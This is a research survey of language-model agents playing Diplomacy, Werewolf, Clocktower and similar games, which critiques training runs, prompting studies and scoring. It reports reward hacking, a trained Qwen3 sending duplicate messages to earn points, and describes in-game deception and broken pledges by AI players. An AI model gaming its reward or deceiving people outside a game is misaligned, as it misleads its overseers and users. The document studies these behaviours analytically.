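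Self-play can remove the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for two-player zero-sum games in which a program scores the same answer from both sides within one group. An answer that earns +1 for one player earns -1 for the other, so the two updates cancel. Using separate copies of the model or separate groups avoids the problem.

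If one model played all seven powers in Diplomacy and the training program compared their scores within a group, the program would partly reward the model for being assigned Turkey instead of Italy. Comparing each power's score only with scores for the same power in other games, such as France with France, avoids this problem.

A model trained against a fixed opponent may learn to beat only that opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model trained with rewards played 50-round matches of a two-player hiding game. It gained about 27 points per match against a simple rule-based opponent, roughly tied with a stronger one, and lost 10 to 12 points against GPT-5.4.

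### Good Start Labs' training runs

Good Start Labs, a company run by Duffy, makes game-based training data for AI developers. Every announced the company's launch as a separate business in *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025).

In December 2025, Good Start Labs trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to play France in full-press games against six copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast. *Diplomacy RL*, the company's published description of the model, reports 3,184 games over 95 hours. Each of the 25 updates used about 128 games in groups of 16. The training used LoRA, as DipLLM's did, and the model had no supervised fine-tuning on Diplomacy beforehand.

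Games lasted at most ten phases, or about three years on the board. France earned one point for each centre gained and lost one for each centre lost. In every phase, it also earned 0.2 points for each centre above its initial three. Each message in a movement phase earned 0.02 points, so 50 messages were worth as much as capturing a centre. France lost points for badly formed commands, messages in other phases and overlong games.

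| Update | Reward | Centres | Most the centres could earn | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 2.79 | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 3.87 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 5.04 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 5.43 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 5.61 | 221 |

A "turn" here is one reply from the model, which may contain several commands. The fourth column is calculated from the reward rule, assuming that France held its final number of centres through all ten phases. This is impossible because centres don't change hands until the first autumn.

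The reward more than tripled, but France gained less than one centre. Unless France often held more centres during the game than at the end, centres account for at most 5.61 of the 7.01 points at the last update. The other 1.40 points would then have to come from messages, the only other source of points, and earning them would take 70 messages per game.

The final average of 4.87 centres is unimpressive for France. No other power can reach Spain or Portugal in 1901, so France can take both and have five centres after one year if it keeps its home centres. The model averaged slightly fewer than five after about three years. However, some games may have stopped early because the software limited each one to 32,000 tokens. The model's number of centres could have risen just because it learned to get through more phases within that limit.

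Good Start Labs planned 240 updates but stopped after 25. It ran no separate evaluation and notes that the figures are training rewards, not benchmark results. They therefore don't show whether the model improved against opponents other than Grok-4-fast, or when playing powers other than France.

### What the model learned

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers from Good Start Labs and elsewhere, examines two such runs. The successful one is probably the published run, since it has the same model, settings and number of updates. The other stopped improving. The paper reports a total training cost of about $30,000, which helps explain why there is only one run of each kind.

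The researchers had another language model, Gemma 3, read the game records, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's internal activity into simpler features. One feature tracked the command that ends a phase, which the successful model learned to use and the other never did. The feature's activity began to differ between the runs at the sixth batch of games, three batches before their rewards diverged. The difference in results therefore seems to have come from a basic skill in operating the software rather than from strategy.

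The successful model also began sending duplicate messages late in training. This is reward hacking, meaning that a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The model also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward, apparently because the behavior had spread from a rewarded action to a similar one.

Some changes are harder to connect to the reward. The model increasingly wrote as Napoleon or an emperor, using royal titles. This might have helped France negotiate, or it might have become common because it happened to appear in games that went well. GRPO can't distinguish between these explanations in a small group of games.

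A language model that read summaries of the games also suggested that deception had increased. When people used this suggestion to identify the later of two short excerpts from training, their accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. This result does not support the idea that training made the model more deceptive, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the excerpts were short and each suggestion received about 15 responses on average.

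### Putting the lessons in a prompt

The researchers also chose ten behaviours associated with training, such as building coalitions and exchanging favours, and added them to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model. The model scored an average of 43.65 over ten games as France, compared with 38.20 over ten games with the ordinary prompt.

The paper reports a t-value of 2.91 (p = 0.006), but this fits 20 games per condition instead of 10. With 10, the published averages and standard deviations give a t-value of about 2.06 and a p-value slightly above 0.05. The result is promising but less certain than the paper suggests.

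If this result holds up, at least some of what training teaches can be written down as advice. However, the experiment has no comparison group given ten other sensible pieces of advice, and Duffy and colleagues had already improved their models' play with human-written instructions. The experiment also doesn't include the trained model, so it can't show how much of the benefit of training a prompt can reproduce.

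### Transfer to other tasks

Duffy (2026) reports in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* that training Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy improved its performance by more than 10% on other games, including the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. The model also did better on Tau2, a test of customer-support conversations, and AssetOpsBench, an IBM test of industrial operations. Duffy attributes these gains to Diplomacy teaching a model to keep track of context, adapt to changing priorities and communicate strategically.

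Practice with commands is a simpler explanation for the gains on Tau2. In the Diplomacy software, the model uses commands to look up the position, read rules, send messages and submit orders, and a customer-support agent works in much the same way. *Corecraft* trained a different model with GRPO in a simulated customer-support job, and that model's score on the retail part of Tau2 rose by 7.4%, so gains on Tau2 don't require training in strategy.

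The unsuccessful Diplomacy run could help separate these explanations. If the model from that run also improved on Tau2, better strategy would be an unlikely cause. Good Start Labs has a commercial interest in the answer because, according to Duffy, the AI developer Arcee already uses the lab's Diplomacy environment to train models.

### A trained policy that chooses among a model's suggestions

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to change the language model. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small separate network to choose among actions that a language model proposes.

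In their version of Werewolf, two of the seven players are secretly Werewolves, who kill someone each night. By day, everyone discusses who the Werewolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. Among the other five, the Doctor can protect a player each night, and the Seer can check whether a player is a Werewolf.

The researchers' motivation was that a model can know the right strategy and still not follow it. When they had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, it correctly reasoned every time that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. An opponent who noticed could win by playing paper, just as a predictable Diplomacy player is easy to beat.

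The Werewolf agent first uses the language model to judge who is lying and what role each player has. The model then proposes several actions, and a trained network assigns each a probability. The network learned from games against itself, its earlier versions and prompted agents with set styles of play. On the first night, an ordinary prompted agent playing as a Werewolf favoured one victim, which a Doctor could exploit, while the trained agent spread its choices almost evenly.

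Xu, Yu and colleagues compared their agent with three prompted agents and a Cicero-inspired agent whose trained policy chose from 13 fixed actions. Each pairing played 100 games in each arrangement of roles. The new agent had the best results against every opponent, both as Villagers (everyone except the Werewolves) and as Werewolves. The researchers had to adapt the other agents to their version of the game, so a better adaptation might have narrowed the gap.

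The ablation is more useful for isolating the effect of reward training. All versions played against the complete agent.

| Version | Wins as Villagers | Wins as Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 30% | 70% |
| Language model chooses among the suggestions | 23% | 61% |
| Language model proposes a single action | 22% | 61% |

If the published error ranges are standard errors, the trained network's advantage is less than two standard errors in each role, but about 2.4 when the roles are combined. Having several suggestions made almost no difference when the language model chose among them itself. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that learning from game results improved the choice among suggestions.

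In games with six humans, the trained agent won 52% of the time, although it had never trained with people. Human players in the same position also won 52%, and a prompted agent won 42%. With about 100 games per role, the trained agent's ten-point lead over the prompted agent is only a little more than one standard error.

### Can rewards teach what imitation can't?

Imitation trains a model to copy another player's moves, usually in positions that player reached. When a model learns from its own games, it also trains on the positions its mistakes lead to. It can find better moves than those in the data and learn how often to vary its play.

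The Werewolf agent gives some evidence of the last advantage. In Diplomacy, Good Start Labs' model clearly learned to earn more reward, but the company has not compared it with an imitation-trained version of the same model. DipLLM also tried PPO, another reward-based method, and got a good no-press player, but it scored below the version trained on search results.

Researchers could compare imitation with GRPO fairly by training two copies of Qwen3 on the same 3,184 games. One copy would imitate the best four games in each group of 16, the other would be trained with GRPO, and both would be tested against opponents not used in training. If the copies did equally well, selecting good games to imitate would be enough, at least at this scale.

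Human opponents would be a harder test. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone, the method used to train DORA, isn't enough for games that involve cooperation with humans. Good Start Labs trained its model against another company's model instead of copies of itself, which may reduce this problem. But nothing in the reward kept Qwen3 close to human play or to its own original style, and a human ally might react badly to receiving the same message several times.

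## Reflection and reasoning aids on models of 2026

In 2024, Richelieu's modules raised a language model's win rate from 0.4% to 6.7%. A stronger model might gain less from such modules because it already plans and considers its neighbours on its own, or it might gain more because it can make better use of advice. The best test is to keep the model fixed and change only the text around it. Two studies from 2026 did this, though neither used the standard Diplomacy map.

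### Playbooks written from self-play

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tests whether a model can improve by writing advice for itself. The model plays ten games against itself, reads the records and results, and writes a strategy playbook. In later games, its prompt begins with this playbook. The model reads the same advice in every game, whereas Richelieu looks up similar past positions.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in three games where a hidden minority plays against a majority. The first, Werewolves, is a version of the game that Xu, Yu and colleagues used. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden Spies try to sabotage. In Spyfall, everyone except the Spy knows a secret location and tries to find the Spy without giving the location away.

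Every player on one side received the added text, and the other side was the same model without it. Each side played 60 deals per game. The table shows the average change in Elo, a rating scale on which a 51-point lead means a 57% chance of winning. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Text added to the prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General advice, written without seeing any game | -17 (-53 to +19) | -18 (-59 to +24) |
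| Playbook written from the rules, then revised twice | -157 (-208 to -106) | +16 (-22 to +55) |
| Lessons from the last three losses | +19 (-18 to +57) | +9 (-35 to +50) |
| Self-play playbook from the same game | +51 (+16 to +90) | +22 (-9 to +55) |
| Self-play playbook from all three games | -25 (-64 to +16) | -21 (-69 to +16) |
| Self-play playbook from the other two games | -13 (-51 to +24) | -45 (-88 to -7) |

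Only one of the twelve results is a clear improvement. Judging by the published win rates, about 92% of the total gain came from one game, Werewolves. With its playbook, GPT-5-mini won 67% of its games as the Werewolves instead of 37%, and 72% as the Villagers instead of 63%. In Resistance and Spyfall, the average gain was about six points.

More rounds of reflection didn't help. In each later round, GPT-5-mini played ten games with its latest playbook and wrote a new one. The second, third and fourth playbooks gained 0 to 19 points over the plain version, compared with 51 for the first. Individual results also varied widely. The Villagers won 72% of their games with the first playbook, 40% with the third and 77% with the fourth.

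The drop to 40% and the recovery are too large for the deals alone to explain, so the quality of the playbooks must vary considerably. The 95% intervals don't cover this variation, because He and colleagues calculated them by resampling deals. The first playbook may just have been a good one. Having the model write 20 first-round playbooks from separate sets of games would show how much a typical playbook helps.

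Advice from other games was no better than no advice, and for Qwen3 it was probably harmful. Most of the damage was to the majority side, whose rating fell by 97 points for GPT-5-mini and 82 for Qwen3 with the playbook from all three games. The useful lessons seem to have been specific to each game's rules, even though every game involves finding hidden opponents. General strategic advice may therefore not carry over to Diplomacy.

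### When a model follows its own bad advice

The worst result in the table came from a playbook that GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules, without playing. It advised players in Werewolves to cast "probe" votes, accusing someone to see who defends them. Villagers who followed this advice cast 48% of their votes against a Werewolf, down from 68% without the playbook. The advice was even worse for the Werewolves. They called for probe votes on the first day in 95% of games, and the Villagers responded by casting 82% of their votes against the Werewolves.

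The Resistance playbook had a similar flaw. It advised a Spy to sabotage every mission that included both Spies, which exposed both of them, and the Spies won only 2% of their games. Qwen3's playbooks contained neither piece of advice, and its results hardly changed.

GPT-5-mini had criticised and revised these playbooks twice, but its reflection drew on no experience of the game and failed to catch the mistakes. Richelieu's reflection at least draws on earlier games. A bad rule in a playbook can also do more damage than a bad memory, because the model reads the rule every time.

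Short advice might still help with a specific fault. In Chameleon, another of the 22 games in SocialGym, players give clues to show that they know a secret word without revealing it to the Chameleon. GPT-5-mini never gave the word as a clue, but in 70% of games it named the word in the later discussion while explaining its suspicions. Across all the models, a caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games when someone had named it, and in 15% when nobody had. The prompt didn't warn players that the Chameleon would read their messages. Adding this warning would be a simple way to test whether advice helps, but the playbook experiment didn't include Chameleon.

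These results are also weak evidence about backbone models far stronger than GPT-4. In SocialGym's tournament, GPT-5-mini's rating in hidden-role games was 1139, compared with 1115 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their 95% intervals overlap. Qwen3 played with its reasoning mode switched off.

### Seven copies of Claude on a Warring States map

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) uses a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a game much closer to Diplomacy. Seven copies of the model play rival Chinese states on a map with 46 territories and 27 supply centres. They exchange messages and give simultaneous orders, including support orders. A state wins by taking 14 centres or by holding the most after 20 rounds.

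Each of the seven agents has its own memory, which persists through a series of games that Chan calls a campaign. After each game, the agent writes down lessons, and in later games it receives up to eight of them before giving orders. The program favours lessons from similar situations and recent games, and those in which the agent expressed more confidence.

Chan changed the prompt of only one state, Han, the smallest and weakest. In some conditions, Han received either the text for a random hexagram, one of 64 symbols in the Chinese divination book I Ching, or three Tarot cards. It had to interpret the text or cards in relation to its position before giving orders. Neither contains information about the game, so if Han played better, the extra reflection would be a likely cause.

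| Condition | What Han received | Games | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | General reflection prompt | 11 | Yan 7, Zhao 2, Chu 1, Qin 1 |
| I Ching | Hexagram each round, I Ching reflection between games | 10 | Yan 4, Chu 4, Qi 1, one draw |
| Tarot | Three cards each round, Tarot reflection between games | 10 | Qin 5, Yan 3, Qi 1, Zhao 1 |
| Scrambled | Hexagram with its English commentary shuffled | 10 | Qi 5, Qin 1, Yan 1, Zhao 1, Wei 1, one draw |
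| I Ching during games only | Hexagram each round, general reflection between games | 10 | Chu 3, Yan 1, six draws |
| I Ching between games only | General prompt each round, I Ching reflection between games | 10 | Qi 3, Yan 2, Chu 1, Wei 1, three draws |

Han didn't win any of the 61 games. It survived to the end in 36% of the control games and in 30% to 50% of the games in the next three conditions, a difference that chance can easily explain. With Tarot, Han's peak averaged 3.0 centres, compared with 2.5 in the control games, but it didn't survive more often. Han was so weak that a small improvement in its play might not have affected these results, so a stronger state would have made a more sensitive test.

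The control prompt also asked Han to reflect, for instance on the greatest threat to its survival. The experiment therefore compares kinds of reflection and can't show whether reflecting is better than not reflecting.

Han played cautiously in every condition. It ordered its units to hold 44.3% of the time in the control games, 53.7% with the I Ching and 61.2% with Tarot. Opus 4.6 is much newer than the models that held too often in the 2025 benchmark, but holding is also more reasonable for a state with about two units. Han kept 96% to 100% of its promises of peace, while the benchmark models kept 70% to 90% of their promises of neutrality. Han may have been more reliable, or it may just have had few opportunities to attack.

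### The scrambled text

The scrambled condition was meant to test whether the meaning of the text matters. If it does, Han should play with the shuffled text as it did in the control games. If only the ritual of consulting a text matters, the results should resemble those with the intact I Ching. Qi won five of the ten games, which fit neither prediction. Han also wrote the most reasoning in this condition, averaging 633 characters per order against 309 in the control games.

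However, the text was only partly scrambled. The program shuffled words by splitting the text at spaces, but Classical Chinese has no spaces between words, so many of the Chinese passages stayed intact, and Opus 4.6 can read them. Each hexagram also kept its name, such as "Peace". In the first six games that were supposed to use the intact I Ching, a configuration error left only hexagram numbers and line diagrams, and the model supplied the meanings from its training. In those games, Han received less text that the model could read than it did in the scrambled condition.

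Han's orders are better evidence against the importance of meaning. Han mentioned the hexagram in the reasoning for 77% of them, but whether its theme was to advance, retreat, wait or cooperate didn't predict what Han did (p = 0.95). The same was true of the Tarot cards (p = 0.69). By contrast, GPT-5-mini followed its playbook's advice on probe votes almost every time. Unlike a hexagram, which gives the model something to think about, a playbook contains instructions that it can carry out.

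### One campaign per condition

Different states won when only Han's prompt changed. Chan reports that such large differences between the first four conditions would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. This calculation treats every game as independent, but games in a campaign share memories. If Yan wins the first few games, all seven agents write lessons about them, and later games may turn out similarly. Each condition in the table had only one campaign, so its ten or eleven games are closer to one observation than to ten.

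The Tarot result changed with the set of games analyzed. Qin's success with Tarot had a p-value of 0.007 after six games, then 0.091 after ten games from several campaigns, and finally 0.006 when all ten games came from one campaign. Yan's share of wins in the control condition also rose from 36% to 64% after Chan replaced four games from mixed campaigns.

In Chan's follow-up, campaigns with the same prompt differed widely. In the I Ching condition, Chu seemed to hold Qin back by invading its home territory through a narrow corridor. Chu invaded in all ten games of one campaign, but the rate across four I Ching campaigns ranged from 40% to 100%. In the first ten games of comparable campaigns, Chu invaded four times with the I Ching and five times with the control prompt.

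The number of games the agents had already played did predict the invasions. This is fairly good evidence that memory alone can change how a strong model plays over a campaign. It doesn't show that the model plays better, because all seven agents learn at the same time and there is no fixed opponent to measure them against. Richelieu's self-play results are more informative about improvement, because the opponent, Cicero, stayed the same.

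Five of ten games ended in a stalemate when Han used the I Ching only during games, and six of ten did when Han used it only between games. No games ended in a stalemate when Han used it at both times or not at all. Chan considers this interaction the strongest result in the study. But each condition again had only one campaign, and all seven agents might have learned from one early stalemate to play for another.

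To test these effects properly, researchers would have to compare campaigns instead of games. With three campaigns for each of two prompts, even perfect separation between the prompts would give a two-sided p-value of 0.10 in a permutation test. Four campaigns per prompt would lower the minimum p-value to 0.03 but would require 80 games, at ten per campaign.

### The same positions without memory

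Chan also ran an experiment that avoids the campaign problem. The model chose Han's orders in 40 positions from real games, using the control prompt, the I Ching or Tarot. It had no memory of earlier games, and no other agents responded to it. Repeating each combination of position and prompt eight times took 960 calls.

The model doesn't always give the same orders, even with the same prompt. Chan measured the difference between sets of orders on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Two answers to the control prompt differed by 0.294 on average. Answers to the I Ching prompt differed from control answers by 0.329, which is within the range of chance. Answers to the Tarot prompt differed from control answers by 0.368, which is slightly more than chance would explain (p = 0.021). The Tarot cards came with explicit recommendations such as "retreat", which might shift the orders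 even if the model doesn't follow them.

Both texts made the model's reasoning about a third longer, but neither significantly changed how often it held. This is the cleanest of Chan's comparisons, and it suggests that longer reasoning alone doesn't make Opus 4.6 less cautious. Chan didn't rate the quality of the orders, so we don't know whether they became better or worse. A search program like the one that produced DipLLM's training data could rate them for positions on the standard map.

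### Competing prompts in a Diplomacy league

Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online league running in late 2026, uses the standard Diplomacy map. Each entrant submits a prompt, and Claude plays all seven powers, using a different entrant's prompt for each. Along with the prompt, Claude receives the position, two years of history and its private notes. Before every movement phase, each power can write one public message and up to six private ones. The players see only the names of the powers, so they can't recognise an ally from an earlier game. If no power wins by reaching 18 centres, each power's score depends on its share of the centres.

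After 475 rounds, the seven listed entries had ratings from 850 to 1158. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 308 points would mean that the top entry beats the bottom one about 85% of the time. One person submitted the top two entries, and another submitted the next two. This fits the idea that some people are better at writing prompts for the game.

But the league isn't a controlled experiment. Entrants can join at different times and can use one of two simple scripted players instead of a prompt. The ratings don't show which parts of the better prompts helped, or whether any of those prompts asked Claude to reflect or set sub-goals.

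The league may be more useful for studying broken promises. Players can attach formal pledges to their messages, for example to keep out of a province or support a particular power, and the software records every broken pledge. Unlike Duffy and colleagues, Softmax doesn't need a language model to decide whether a vague message was a promise. But the software wouldn't record informal promises, so a player could lie in ordinary messages and still have no broken pledges on record.

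### Differences between models in Blood on the Clocktower

The choice of model may matter more than any of these additions to the prompt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf but more complicated. Players have special powers, and the good team wins by voting to execute the evil team's leader, the Demon.

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games. By comparison, GPT-5-mini's best playbook added 51 points, although the games and opponents were different.

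Astra might not be as far ahead in Diplomacy, because each team consisted of copies of one model, whereas a Diplomacy player usually has to cooperate with rivals who think differently.

Some of the deception was clearly planned. In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who receives information about evil players. A teammate, calling himself "expendable", privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, later confirmed that he had been evil, and came to trust the Demon, whose team won. Because the private message came before the accusation, the intent is much clearer than in most of the broken promises from the 2025 Diplomacy games.

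## What the cases share and where they differ

Five of the systems play standard Diplomacy with a language model as all or part of the player, but they have little else in common.

| | Cicero | Richelieu | DipLLM | AI Diplomacy benchmark | Good Start Labs' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Dialogue model (2.7 billion parameters) plus a planner | GPT-4 and three others | Llama 3 (8 billion) | 12 models, from 12 billion up | Qwen3 (235 billion) |
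| Weights changed for the game | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source of game knowledge | Human games and messages, self-play | Advice in the prompt, memory of self-play | Search values anchored to human play | Advice in the prompt | Rewards from its own games |
| Help with orders | A network trained on human games proposes them | Map data (order prompt unpublished) | Short list for each unit | List of most legal orders, retries | Commands for looking up the position and rules |
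| Search during play | Yes | No | Not in most tests | No | No |
| Press | Full | Full and none | None | Full, with one no-press comparison | Full |
| Opponents | 82 humans | Cicero, AutoGPT, mixed older agents | Six copies of one agent | Six copies of Devstral-Small | Six copies of Grok-4-fast |
| Games | 40 | Typically 1,000 per test | Not stated | 20 per model | 3,184, all for training |
| Main measure | Sum-of-squares score | Outcome rates, C-Diplo points | Sum-of-squares score, outcome rates | Years survived, centres, bonus | Training reward |

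The systems differ in almost every row of the table, so a difference in performance between two of them can't be attributed to prompting or fine-tuning. Only the DipLLM ablation changes the weights and keeps everything else the same. Cicero is the only one of the five whose main result comes from games against people.

### Where the knowledge of the game comes from

Every strong agent got knowledge of Diplomacy from somewhere other than general text, though the papers' descriptions of this are easy to misread. Guan and colleagues write that Richelieu needs no task-specific human data, meaning records of human games, but the agent still starts with what they call domain knowledge, in addition to the rules and the map. Duffy and colleagues say that their models play without specialised training, meaning that nobody changed the weights, but people spent months improving the prompts. Xu and colleagues'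 1.5% figure for data does not count the human games used to train DipNet.

DORA learned without human knowledge and developed conventions incompatible with human ones, which suggests that human knowledge does more than speed up learning in a game where players need one another's help.

If the map changed, each agent would need a different amount of this knowledge replaced. Cicero would need thousands of new human games with messages. DipLLM would need a new DipNet, a new value network and new search labels. Richelieu would need new advice and a new round of self-play, while the AI Diplomacy models would need only new prompts and map data. Prompting is the most portable method, and Chan's games on a Warring States map show that it can be moved to another map in practice. But portability is not the same as skill, and none of these agents has played well-matched opponents on both an old and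 a new map.

General text may also be a poor source of strategy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that their models ordered units to hold so often because the training data contained little about Diplomacy strategy. If so, general reasoning did not make up for the missing knowledge.

### Why the scores have no common scale

Two of the papers report a win rate of 6.7%. In one, the complete Richelieu had this rate when playing three seats against four copies of Cicero, slightly above the average of 6.4% per seat in those games. In the other, Llama 3 without fine-tuning had this rate when playing alone against six copies of DipNet, and its sum-of-squares score was well below an equal share.

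The papers also label outcomes differently. When somebody wins outright, Guan and colleagues count every other player as "defeated", even one with many centres, while Xu and colleagues count anyone who still holds a centre as a survivor. Suppose France wins with 18 centres after Austria, Italy and Germany have lost all of theirs. Guan and colleagues would count all six losers as defeated, but Xu and colleagues would count England, Russia and Turkey as survivors if they still held centres.

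| Power | Centres | Richelieu's outcome | C-Diplo share | DipLLM's outcome | Sum-of-squares score | AI Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18 | Win | 93.9% | Win | 74.7% | 53 |
| Turkey | 9 | Defeated | 1.0% | Survived | 18.7% | 34 |
| Russia | 5 | Defeated | 1.0% | Survived | 5.8% | 30 |
| England | 2 | Defeated | 1.0% | Survived | 0.9% | 27 |
| Germany | 0 | Defeated | 1.0% | Defeated | 0% | 11 |
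| Italy | 0 | Defeated | 1.0% | Defeated | 0% | 8 |
| Austria | 0 | Defeated | 1.0% | Defeated | 0% | 5 |

The last column applies the AI Diplomacy formula to all seven powers, although the benchmark scored only France. Good Start Labs' reward can't be calculated from a final position, because it depends on what France held in each phase and how many messages it sent.

The sum-of-squares column assumes that winners are scored by the same formula as other players. Xu and colleagues seem to have scored winners this way, because DipLLM scored 60.7% against a group of opponents that it beat outright in 69.7% of games. If each win had earned the full score, DipLLM would have scored at least 69.7%.

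Turkey's result varies widely between scoring systems. It scored no higher than Austria under C-Diplo, even though Austria had been out of the game for ten years. It received more than an equal share under sum-of-squares, and its AI Diplomacy score of 34 is above the averages of five of the 12 models in that benchmark.

The choice of scoring rule can even reverse a ranking. If every game ended like this one, an agent that got France's result in a tenth of its games and Austria's in the rest would average 10.3% under C-Diplo and 7.5% under sum-of-squares. An agent that always got Turkey's result would average 1.0% and 18.7%. Real agents are rarely this lopsided, but a cautious agent and a reckless one could easily swap ranks.

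The rule for counting defeats has a large effect on Richelieu's published rates. In the games with four Richelieu seats, one player won outright 45.4% of the time, and each outright win counted as a defeat for the other six players. Those defeats alone give an average defeat rate of 38.9%, so most of the reported 44.9% would remain even if no player had ever lost its last centre.

Two similar defeat rates in the papers are not comparable, because the papers count defeats differently. Richelieu's backbone, without any added modules, was defeated in 94.6% of games, and Llama 3, without fine-tuning or factorisation, was defeated in 95.7%. Llama lost all its centres in those defeats, while Richelieu's backbone may still have held several when a copy of Cicero won.

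The two papers also define "survived" differently. Guan and colleagues put a player who leads a drawn game in a separate category. In Xu and colleagues' main table, wins, survivals and defeats add up to 100%, so the survivors must include such leaders. Comparing the two agents would require rescoring the original games from their final positions.

### Costs before and during play

Fine-tuning shifts much of the work from playing games to preparing the agent. Cicero is the extreme case, since it used a large collection of human messages and up to 448 graphics processors for simulated games. DipLLM needed far fewer resources to train, but it relied on labels from a search.

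If the 500 games in the data-size test had about 20 movement phases each, the search had to evaluate about 10,000 positions to produce those labels. SearchBot took at least two minutes per turn on one graphics processor. At that speed, the labels would take about 14 days on a single processor. DipLLM's search may well have been faster, since a value network judged the results, but this shows that labelling even a small dataset can take substantial computation. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to train DipNet and the value network.

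DipLLM uses little compute during play. Its prompts were limited to 2,048 tokens in training, and it calls the model once for each unit. With 30 units on the board and 20 movement phases, seven copies of DipLLM would make 600 calls and use at most 1.2 million tokens. The calls for one player's turn share the same board text, so a server could process that text once and reuse the result. Most Welfare Diplomacy games used more than three million prompt tokens, many with far larger models, although those players also had to negotiate.

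Prompted agents need no training hardware, but every game costs money. The AI Diplomacy benchmark cost from $15 to $250 per model, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game. At the higher price, the roughly $30,000 that Good Start Labs spent on training would pay for about 2,400 games. So training makes financial sense only for someone who needs a very large number of games, wants a smaller model to do the work of a larger one, or expects the skill to be useful outside Diplomacy.

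Richelieu falls between the two. Its self-play games use the same expensive model calls as its real ones, and the benefit of playing more of them eventually levels off. Guan and colleagues warn that as the memory grows, a search may return several nearly identical cases, giving the agent less useful information.

The largest cost of the prompted agents may be the human work of writing strategy advice, redesigning the board descriptions and finding out which instructions stopped the models from ordering their units to hold. Nobody has priced this work. It counts as neither training nor inference, so a table of computing costs makes prompted agents look cheaper to develop than they were.

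### Which skills each study measures

The table below shows how far each study measures the five main skills in Diplomacy. "Separate" means the study measures the skill by itself, and "partly" means its measure captures only some of the skill. "Mixed" means the skill affects the results but can't be separated from the others. A dash means the study doesn't test the skill or other software does the work.

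| Study | Legal orders | Tactics | Prediction | Negotiation | Long-range planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's league games | – | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Cicero's persuasion of humans | – | Mixed | Mixed | Separate | Mixed |
| Welfare Diplomacy | Separate | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Richelieu | Mixed | Mixed | Partly | Mixed | Mixed |
| DipLLM | – | Mixed | Mixed | – | Mixed |
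| AI Diplomacy | Separate | Partly | Mixed | Partly | Mixed |
| Fine-tuning on human messages | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Good Start Labs' training | Partly | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Warring States games | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Writing legal orders is the easiest skill to measure, but it reveals little about a model's other skills. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested small models on a newly designed strategy game. When two open models with three and eight billion parameters answered in free text, 98% of their decisions were invalid. When the software restricted them to legal moves, they still lost to a player that moved at random. The larger model won 10% of those games (95% interval 4% to 21%), and shuffling the list of moves didn't change the result.

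Lucca had predicted before the games that the models would beat the random player. Two systems built to make decisions did beat it, also without making any invalid moves, so the game does reward skill. The language models were small and cheap, so their result is only weak evidence about the strongest ones. But it makes it more likely that much of Llama 3 8B's score before fine-tuning in the DipLLM ablation came from the candidate lists.

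None of these studies measures prediction separately. Richelieu's test of social reasoning comes closest, but it only involved other Richelieu agents. The results also barely differed between the backbone models, with Llama 3's accuracy within 0.6 percentage points of GPT-4's for both relationships and intentions. Guan and colleagues describe this as consistent with the agents' overall performance, but the differences are so small that something else probably explains why GPT-4 won more games.

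No study isolates long-range planning either. Researchers could measure the quality of sub-goals like Richelieu's by having different models write the goals and the same program choose orders based on them. Any difference in the results would then come from the goals.

Chess research has a similar gap, although chess has no alliances and its engines can grade every move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorts 84 groups of chess studies by kind of agent, stage of reasoning and method of evaluation, and lists explicit planning among the areas that still need work.

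### Does skill at Diplomacy carry over?

Duffy and colleagues are optimistic that strategic reasoning comes from ordinary language training and grows with model size. Their strongest argument is that the models have no component built for Diplomacy, so whatever allowed o3 to do so much better than Gemma must be a general ability that should be available for other tasks too. They add that Diplomacy is too open-ended for models to succeed by memorisation.

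This is a good argument that some general ability is involved, but part of that ability may just be accuracy in writing orders. Such accuracy would probably carry over to many office tasks, but it wouldn't be enough for a negotiation or a military crisis.

Results from other games also make the link between model size and performance less certain. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models on five standard problems from game theory, including an auction, a contest over several battlefields and the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by daring while the other backs down. The models' success varied by game, and larger models were not reliably better. Models also differed in habits such as how often they dared in Chicken, so the study describes choosing a model as choosing a strategy. The same could be true in Diplomacy, where a habit of attacking may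 work mainly against passive opponents.

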